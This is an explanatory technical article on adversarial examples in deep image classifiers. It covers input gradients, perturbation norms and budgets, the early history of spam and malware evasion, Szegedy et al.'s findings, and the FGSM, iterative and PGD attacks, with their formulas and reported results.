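# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks and the penalties on input gradients meant to prevent them

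## What are adversarial examples and input gradients?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on the subject concerns deep neural networks that classify images. In the example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network may label a photograph of a panda correctly and then give a different answer for a second picture that a person cannot tell apart from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the effect in deep image classifiers and introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

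An attacker usually finds the change to an image by computing the derivative of the network's error with respect to each pixel. The sign of the derivative shows whether to raise or lower that pixel's value to increase the error. Together these derivatives form the input gradient, and one family of defences trains the network to keep it small.

### Classifiers and the cross-entropy loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide has hw of them, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

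Three collections of labelled images recur in this field:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in 10 classes, as grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in 10 classes, at 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive them at 224 × 224 pixels in colour, or 150,528 values, and course slides from Hacettepe University (2017) put the training set at 1.2 million images.

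A classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns one score per class. In the usual form, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each class i. The softmax then replaces each z_i with exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The function also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ.

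Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 4.6 at p = 0.01. It is used instead of a count of errors because an error count is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its derivative is useless. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) therefore treats the cross-entropy as a smooth substitute for the error count.

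### Two gradients of one loss

The loss J(θ, x, y) depends on the weights θ, the input x and the correct label y, so it can be differentiated with respect to either the weights or the input.

The gradient of the loss J with respect to the weights, ∇_θ J, has one entry per weight. Training holds the images fixed and lowers the loss by moving the weights a little way against this gradient, repeating this over the whole training set. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇_x J, has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation, which computes the first gradient, also computes the second efficiently, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. An attacker who moves the pixels along ∇_x J raises the loss, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern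 Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes as "undoing training".

The smallest useful example is logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers. It computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and converts it into a probability p for class 1. For an image that does belong to class 1, the two gradients are

∇_w J = −(1 − p) x and ∇_x J = −(1 − p) w.

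So the weight gradient is a multiple of the image, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. An attacker gains most by changing the pixels with large weights, however dark or bright those pixels are. Both gradients include the factor 1 − p, so both shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer, whatever the size of the weights.

When the input changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately ∇_x J · δ, which is each pixel's gradient entry times that pixel's change, summed over all pixels. This extends the straight-line estimate from school calculus to many variables. The estimate becomes exact only as δ approaches zero.

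### Jacobian and Lipschitz constant

The input gradient contains the derivatives of the loss alone, while the Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input value. The Jacobian is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input value. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 outputs and 150,528 input values, it has about 150 million entries. By the chain rule, the input gradient ∇_x J is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian. The weight of each row is the predicted probability p of its class, except for the correct class, whose row has weight p − 1.

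Jacobians also matter for networks that do not classify, such as autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. An encoder turns the input into a list of hidden features, usually shorter than the input, and a decoder turns those features back into an approximation of the input. Training needs no labels because the loss is the distance between the input and the reconstruction. In a survey of autoencoders, Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) write the encoder's Jacobian with one row per hidden feature, so each entry is the derivative of a feature with respect to an input value.

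The gradient and the Jacobian give slopes at one input, and these can be quite different a short distance away. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change anywhere. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between f(x) and f(x + r) is never more than L times the length of r, for any x and r. If a classifier's logits have Lipschitz constant L, and the top logit exceeds the runner-up by m, then no change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the label.

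L is hard to compute for a deep network, but multiplying bounds for the individual layers gives an upper bound on it. Szegedy and colleagues did this for AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012. The bounds for its eight layers of weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The researchers stress that a large bound does not show that an adversarial example exists nearby, although a small one guarantees that none does.

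### Perturbation budgets and norms

Most current work shares the definition of a successful adversarial perturbation given by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. Let y be the correct label of x. A vector δ, drawn from a stated set of allowed changes, is a successful adversarial perturbation if the classifier's label for x + δ is not y. The allowed set normally consists of every δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Alternatively, one can look for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's label. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) explains that a fixed budget is preferred because the exact minimum is generally hard to find in a deep network.

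An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The distinction matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed for the other, whereas a targeted attack can aim to make it label a dog as an aeroplane.

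The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a vector. Three are common here.

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (3, −4, 0) | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute values | 7 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest absolute value | 4 | ℓ1 |

An ℓ∞ constraint limits the change to each pixel value but lets the attacker alter every pixel. An ℓ1 constraint limits the total change across all pixels, which the attacker may concentrate in a few. An ℓ2 constraint limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

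The dual norm of the input gradient determines how much an attacker with a given budget can raise the loss, by a linear estimate. Suppose an image has three pixel values and its input gradient is (3, −4, 0). Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best change raises the first value by ε and lowers the second by ε. The loss then rises by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along the gradient and raises the loss by 5ε. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best change lowers only the second value, which has the steepest slope, and raises the loss by 4ε. In each case the rise is ε times the gradient's size in the dual norm. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the dual norm appears only because the attacker fits the change to the gradient, so that the pixels' contributions add up. With random noise,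 they would mostly cancel.

### What ε = 4/255 means

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, one step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by at most four steps, or about 1.6% of the full range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and a value of 2 anywhere from 0 to 6, since values cannot go below zero.

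Croce and colleagues use ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Perturbations can be much larger on MNIST, where pixels are close to pure black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked it with ε = 0.25, or about 64/255, reasoning that people can still read the digits easily.

Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable, and an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget means little without the image size. If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change grows with the square root of the number of values. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by half as much, 4/255, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

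### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change between queries. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

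Someone without even that access can train a similar model, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model frequently fools another. Gray-box attacks fall between these cases, with the attacker having partial knowledge, such as the network's layout but not its weights.

Researchers test defences mainly against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the full model. Few real attackers have it, but researchers test this way because a defence should hold in the worst case. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls white-box attacks the most challenging threat scenario.

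### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under attack, at a stated norm and budget. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 900, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%.

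Strictly, an image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed change. Checking this exactly is NP-hard for budgets in these norms, even for networks with a single layer, so Croce and colleagues report the model's accuracy under attack. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one. To keep results comparable, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

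Even the best defended models are much less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against perturbations of up to 8/255, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255.

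### What a small norm leaves out

The norm is easier to write down than the real requirement, which is that a person would not notice the change, or at least would not change their own answer because of it. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance measure captures human similarity perfectly, and recent results support them. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured changes of 8/255 with LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look. The average was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A person could see the change on close inspection in a minority of images. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), however, a panel of six election-security experts accepted 16/255 as imperceptible by majority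 vote. The right budget evidently depends on the images and the viewer.

The size of a change also doesn't determine how visible it is. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) found that spreading out the changes made by one ℓ1 attack on an ImageNet model, by limiting each value's change to 4/255, cut the median LPIPS score by about 68%. LPIPS is a computed estimate of how different two images look, and the paper does not claim that people would miss the change.

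The larger gap concerns changes that are big in every norm but don't alter what the picture means. Rotating a photograph of a panda by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, but the photograph still shows a panda. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) cites earlier findings that the best ℓ∞-robust models of the time remained vulnerable to rotations and shifts. A printed patch placed in a scene may replace some pixels completely. Vassilev and colleagues describe eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and black and white stickers that fool a road-sign classifier. Both are plainly visible but unlikely to alarm a passer-by. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small-norm changes necessary but not sufficient.

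Attackers outside the laboratory have little reason to keep their changes within a limit set by a norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients.

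## How were deep networks first shown to be fooled?

People had been evading simpler machine-learning classifiers for about ten years before anyone reported adversarial examples in deep networks. Spammers, for instance, misspelled words that filters had learned to block, such as "vi@gra" for "Viagra", and padded their messages with words from ordinary email.

### Evasion of spam filters and malware detectors

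In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with a cost assigned to each change the adversary makes to a message. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. The adversary looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message through. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but they gave a fast approximate method.

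In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek attacked two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words to each message got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. Adding words picked at random from a dictionary instead made a message look more like spam.

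Both filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a 2013 nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. The strongest attack its designers could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, but it did not use the detector's gradient.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the classifier's gradient in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. Their attack starts from a malicious PDF and repeatedly changes its features in the direction that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the attack pulls the file back to that limit. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attack could only add keywords, because deleting objects can corrupt a file. Five to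 ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. An attacker without access to the model could train a substitute on 100 files, attack that, and do only slightly worse. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that attacks transfer between models.

The small neural networks in the study seemed much more robust, but only because the attack stalled. Their score was almost flat for files they confidently marked as malicious, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow, an early case of gradient masking. Adding a second term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones let the attack continue.

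Biggio and colleagues also altered an MNIST "3" until a linear support vector machine classified it as a "7". The later history, however, describes the MNIST classifiers they attacked as nonlinear.

### The search for the smallest change

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep networks had learned, not security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label a network gave it. They expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

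Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x with m pixel values, and let l be a wrong label chosen in advance. The problem is to find the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. This is the spammer's camouflage problem again, with the ℓ2 length of the change as the quantity to minimize. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Deep networks have no such formula, and the condition f(x + r) = l is hard to work with because the label jumps from one class to another, leaving no slope to follow.

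Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with the loss for the target label, which is smooth:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard minimisation method that follows the gradient downhill and uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. "Box-constrained" means it keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. It uses an input gradient computed for the target label instead of the correct one.

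The constant c sets how heavily the method penalizes changes to the image. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if c is too low, the label changes but the image changes more than it needs to. A line search finds the value of c at which the attack only just succeeds. In the paper's formula, c multiplies |r|, so this value is the largest c that still gives the target label. The paper specifies the smallest, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.

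The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A deep network's loss is not convex, so there may be a smaller change that the search misses. The method is also slow because each image takes many gradient steps for each value of c. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced the following year, needs only one gradient step per image.

### Ostriches and digits

The attack worked on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, in all the networks they studied. In the best-known examples, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it then labelled all of them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. That is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The attack also worked on a network of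 about a billion weights that had learned its features from unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on those features no longer recognised the cars in the altered images.

The table below compares models from the MNIST experiments. Its last column gives the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero.

| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
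|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise does much less damage than an adversarial change of the same size, so a network can pass a test with random noise and still fail under attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left the digits easy to read but reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network.

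Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. The linear model with the strongest weight decay needed the largest change to be fooled, 0.14, but it misclassified a fifth of the test images even without an attack. The penalty must have helped by changing the relative sizes of the weights, because shrinking w and b by the same factor shrinks both the top and the bottom of the formula for a linear classifier and leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The linear model with the least weight decay was about as easy to fool as the two sigmoid networks, so depth is not necessary for the effect.

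The autoencoder-based classifier had 400 hidden units that learned features by reconstructing digits. Szegedy and colleagues then trained a softmax classifier on those features, which were kept fixed. Fooling this model took a distortion of 0.086, about 48% more than for the smaller sigmoid network and 32% more than for the larger one. Its test error was only slightly higher than theirs. They wrote that it seemed the most resilient of the models but was "not fully immune either". This is weak evidence that autoencoder training improves robustness, because there was only one such model and it also differed from the sigmoid networks in depth, width and weight decay.

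In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training set, an early form of adversarial training. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also made adversarial changes to the outputs of the hidden layers. These error rates are for unaltered images and don't measure whether the network had become harder to fool.

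### Transfer between networks

If adversarial examples came from accidents in one training run, a second network should classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving each MNIST model the examples they had made for the others.

Some of the error rates overstate the effect of the adversarial examples. Examples made for the smaller sigmoid network gave 21.1% errors on the linear model with the strongest weight decay, but that model already misclassified 21% of the unaltered training images. The two sigmoid networks are a fairer test because neither made any errors on those unaltered images. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. The autoencoder-based classifier was again the hardest to fool, with error rates of 2% to 2.7% on examples from either sigmoid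 network.

These models had all learned from the same images. For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, A and B, and trained three new networks. They attacked test images, then scaled each change up to a distortion of 0.1. Each network misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of the unaltered test images.

| Examples made for | Tested on | Errors at original distortion (about 0.06) | Errors at distortion 0.1 |
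|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100 network, half A | 123-456 network, half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| 100-100 network, half A | 100-100 network, half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456 network, half A | 100-100 network, half A | 6.25% | 96% |
| 123-456 network, half A | 100-100 network, half B | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100 network, half B | 100-100 network, half A | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100 network, half B | 123-456 network, half A | 8.2% | 50% |
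| Gaussian noise | all three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

(The names give the number of units in each network's two hidden layers.)

At the original distortion, fewer than one in ten examples fooled a network trained on the other half. The attack stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary of the network it targets, so an example fails on another network whose boundary lies even slightly farther out. At a distortion of 0.1, error rates across halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images. The direction of the change clearly carries over from one network to another, so adversarial examples are not an artefact of one training run or one sample of images. However, this evidence comes from only three small, fully connected networks of the same type, and both halves came from one collection of digits. For convolutional networks, Szegedy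 and colleagues had only early, qualitative results from AlexNet.

### Bounds for the layers of AlexNet

To see where the instability might arise, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. For a fully connected layer, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the image, they used a Fourier transform to split the calculation into one small matrix per frequency, and took the largest stretch at any frequency. The steps between these layers do not magnify the change further, because neither rectifiers, which set negative values to zero, nor max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, can move two vectors farther apart.

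The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, excluding the separate factor for AlexNet's normalisation layers.

Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by 10. With this Lipschitz constant, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the change to the input has an ℓ2 length below about 0.000009. The smallest change to an ordinary image, one step in one colour value, has a length of about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to such an image. This doesn't mean that a harmful change exists, because the product combines the largest magnification of every layer, and a layer may never produce the change that the next layer magnifies most.

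Later measurements showed that the product can be far too high. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, even for a network with two layers. They also trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search comes close to the true value. For one with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave about 17. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product was about 2,510, but the largest local value at any of 500 ImageNet images was 1.44. They could still fool this network by changing an image by roughly 1% of its ℓ2 length in the direction to which the network was most sensitive. A modest magnification is enough to change the network's answer if the correct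 class has only a small lead.

Since a small bound would rule out nearby adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. They did not test this, but it was the first hint of the defences that penalise a network's sensitivity to its input. Their penalty would act on the weights and cover all inputs, whereas an input-gradient penalty measures the slope only at the training images.

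Multiplying the norms of the layers is arguably still the most popular way to bound a large network's Lipschitz constant, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), but the resulting bound may be "overly conservative". Researchers who want a guarantee now usually build a limit on the constant into the network. Such defences have traditionally fixed the constant at 1, according to *LiST* (2026). In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled these networks to between one and two billion weights on ImageNet.

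### The "dense pockets" conjecture

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network that classifies new images well would fail on images that look the same as those it gets right. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to almost every image.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that is meant to separate positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test. Yet every number it gets right has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, which it gets wrong.

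The analogy cannot hold literally for a neural network. The bound for AlexNet is huge but finite, so every image whose correct class has a clear lead is surrounded by a small region in which the label stays the same. Likewise, an adversarial example whose wrong class has a clear lead is surrounded by a region with the same wrong label, so it is not an isolated point.

The transfer experiment is also evidence against thin pockets. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, every example still fooled the network it was made for. If the pockets were thin, many of the examples should have passed through them and stopped fooling the network.

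Later work mostly suggests that adversarial images fill large regions rather than occurring in isolation. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) explains that this matters in practice because isolated images would be much less worrying. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Gu and Rigazio found that pockets of adversarial examples are relatively large and locally continuous, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued for large regions spanning many dimensions.

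The low-probability half of the conjecture is somewhat better supported. Random noise rarely produces adversarial examples, as the MNIST results show. But *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a demonstration by Gilmer and colleagues that adversarial examples can also occur where ordinary inputs are common, which rules out low probability as a general explanation. The paper also notes other evidence that seems to conflict with that demonstration.

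The conjecture also didn't explain why training would produce such pockets. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed instead that networks can be fooled because they behave too much like linear functions.

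## How do attacks use the input gradient?

The simplest attacks assume that the input gradient is constant within the perturbation budget. Under that assumption, they can solve for the adversarial example exactly. Later attacks recompute the gradient after every small step, replace the loss with one that is easier to optimize, or don't use the gradient at all.

### The first-order attack

The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss most, among all changes of size at most ε. This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network because the loss is curved and has many separate peaks. The attacker therefore replaces the loss with its tangent at x:

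J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g · δ, where g = ∇_x J(θ, x, y).

J(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g · δ as large as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each entry of δ separately, so the best change is δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

The dot product g · δ equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best change therefore points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.

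Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for any norm, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

Take an image with two pixel values, an input gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1.

- The ℓ2 attack adds 0.1 × (3, −4)/5 = (0.06, −0.08). The loss rises by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ attack adds (0.1, −0.1). The loss rises by 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7.

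The ℓ∞ attack raises the loss more here only because its limit allows a larger change. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.141, and an ℓ2 attack of the same length would raise the loss by 0.707, slightly more than the ℓ∞ attack does.

An attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, so the loss is about 0.105. If the tangent were exact, the ℓ2 attack would raise the loss to 0.605, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55, and the network would still be right. The ℓ∞ attack would raise it to 0.805, a probability of 0.45, which would change the label if there were only two classes.

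The lemma describes a linear approximation of the loss, and the actual loss may curve away from it within the perturbation budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. Research on attacks after 2014 has largely concerned cases where that term does not dominate.

### The fast gradient sign method

The ℓ∞ solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

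x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method avoids the main weakness of the L-BFGS attack, which is that it is slow. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in one backpropagation, then adds ε times the sign of that gradient to every pixel value. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts this term instead.

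For logistic regression the method is exact, because the score w·x + b is already a straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it made 1.6% errors. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%. They also tested it on three classifiers with ten classes:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
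| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. On MNIST, the maxout network resisted the attack slightly more often than the shallow classifier, but it was far more confident when it was wrong. The limit on perturbation size for CIFAR-10 doesn't translate directly into brightness, because the researchers had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

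The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. An attack with ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to the photograph. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3. Even their smallest budget, ε = 2, which lets each pixel value change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly the same up to ε = 32 and approached zero only at ε = 128, when people could no longer recognise the images either. With a larger budget, FGSM takes a longer step in the direction it computed at the original image, and that direction can be wrong farther away.

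### Taking many small steps

The basic iterative method, from the same paper, repairs this by computing a new gradient after each small step:

x₀ = x, x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇_x J(θ, x_t, y))).

The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 8, the attack therefore runs for ten iterations, enough to change a pixel value by the full 8 and then adjust it twice. If the gradient for a pixel changes sign between iterations, the attack can raise the pixel's value and later lower it, where FGSM would only raise it.

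For budgets below 48, the iterative method produced better adversarial images than FGSM. A targeted version, which steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so it always climbs towards the same peak of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start. Their projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

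1. Pick a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the input gradient there and take a step of size α. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the step follows the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value. For ℓ2, it means shrinking the total change to length ε if it has become longer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If there is time, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

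For example, suppose the budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255. A pixel that starts at its original value of 120 and always has a positive gradient goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128.

(The name is slightly confusing because the attack climbs the loss. It is gradient descent on the negative loss.)

Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by more than ten percentage points. On their robust MNIST network, running 40-step PGD with 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

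They also cite a misleading FGSM result. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, but an attacker with any budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that robust.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The local maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find maxima with much higher loss. This was reasonable for their own networks, but it does not hold in general, because PGD can fail to reach the maxima at all on networks with some later defences.

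### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD both need a maximum size for the change to the input, set in advance. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, point out two drawbacks of these attacks. They can miss an adversarial example just beyond that limit, and they raise the loss without requiring a wrong label. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

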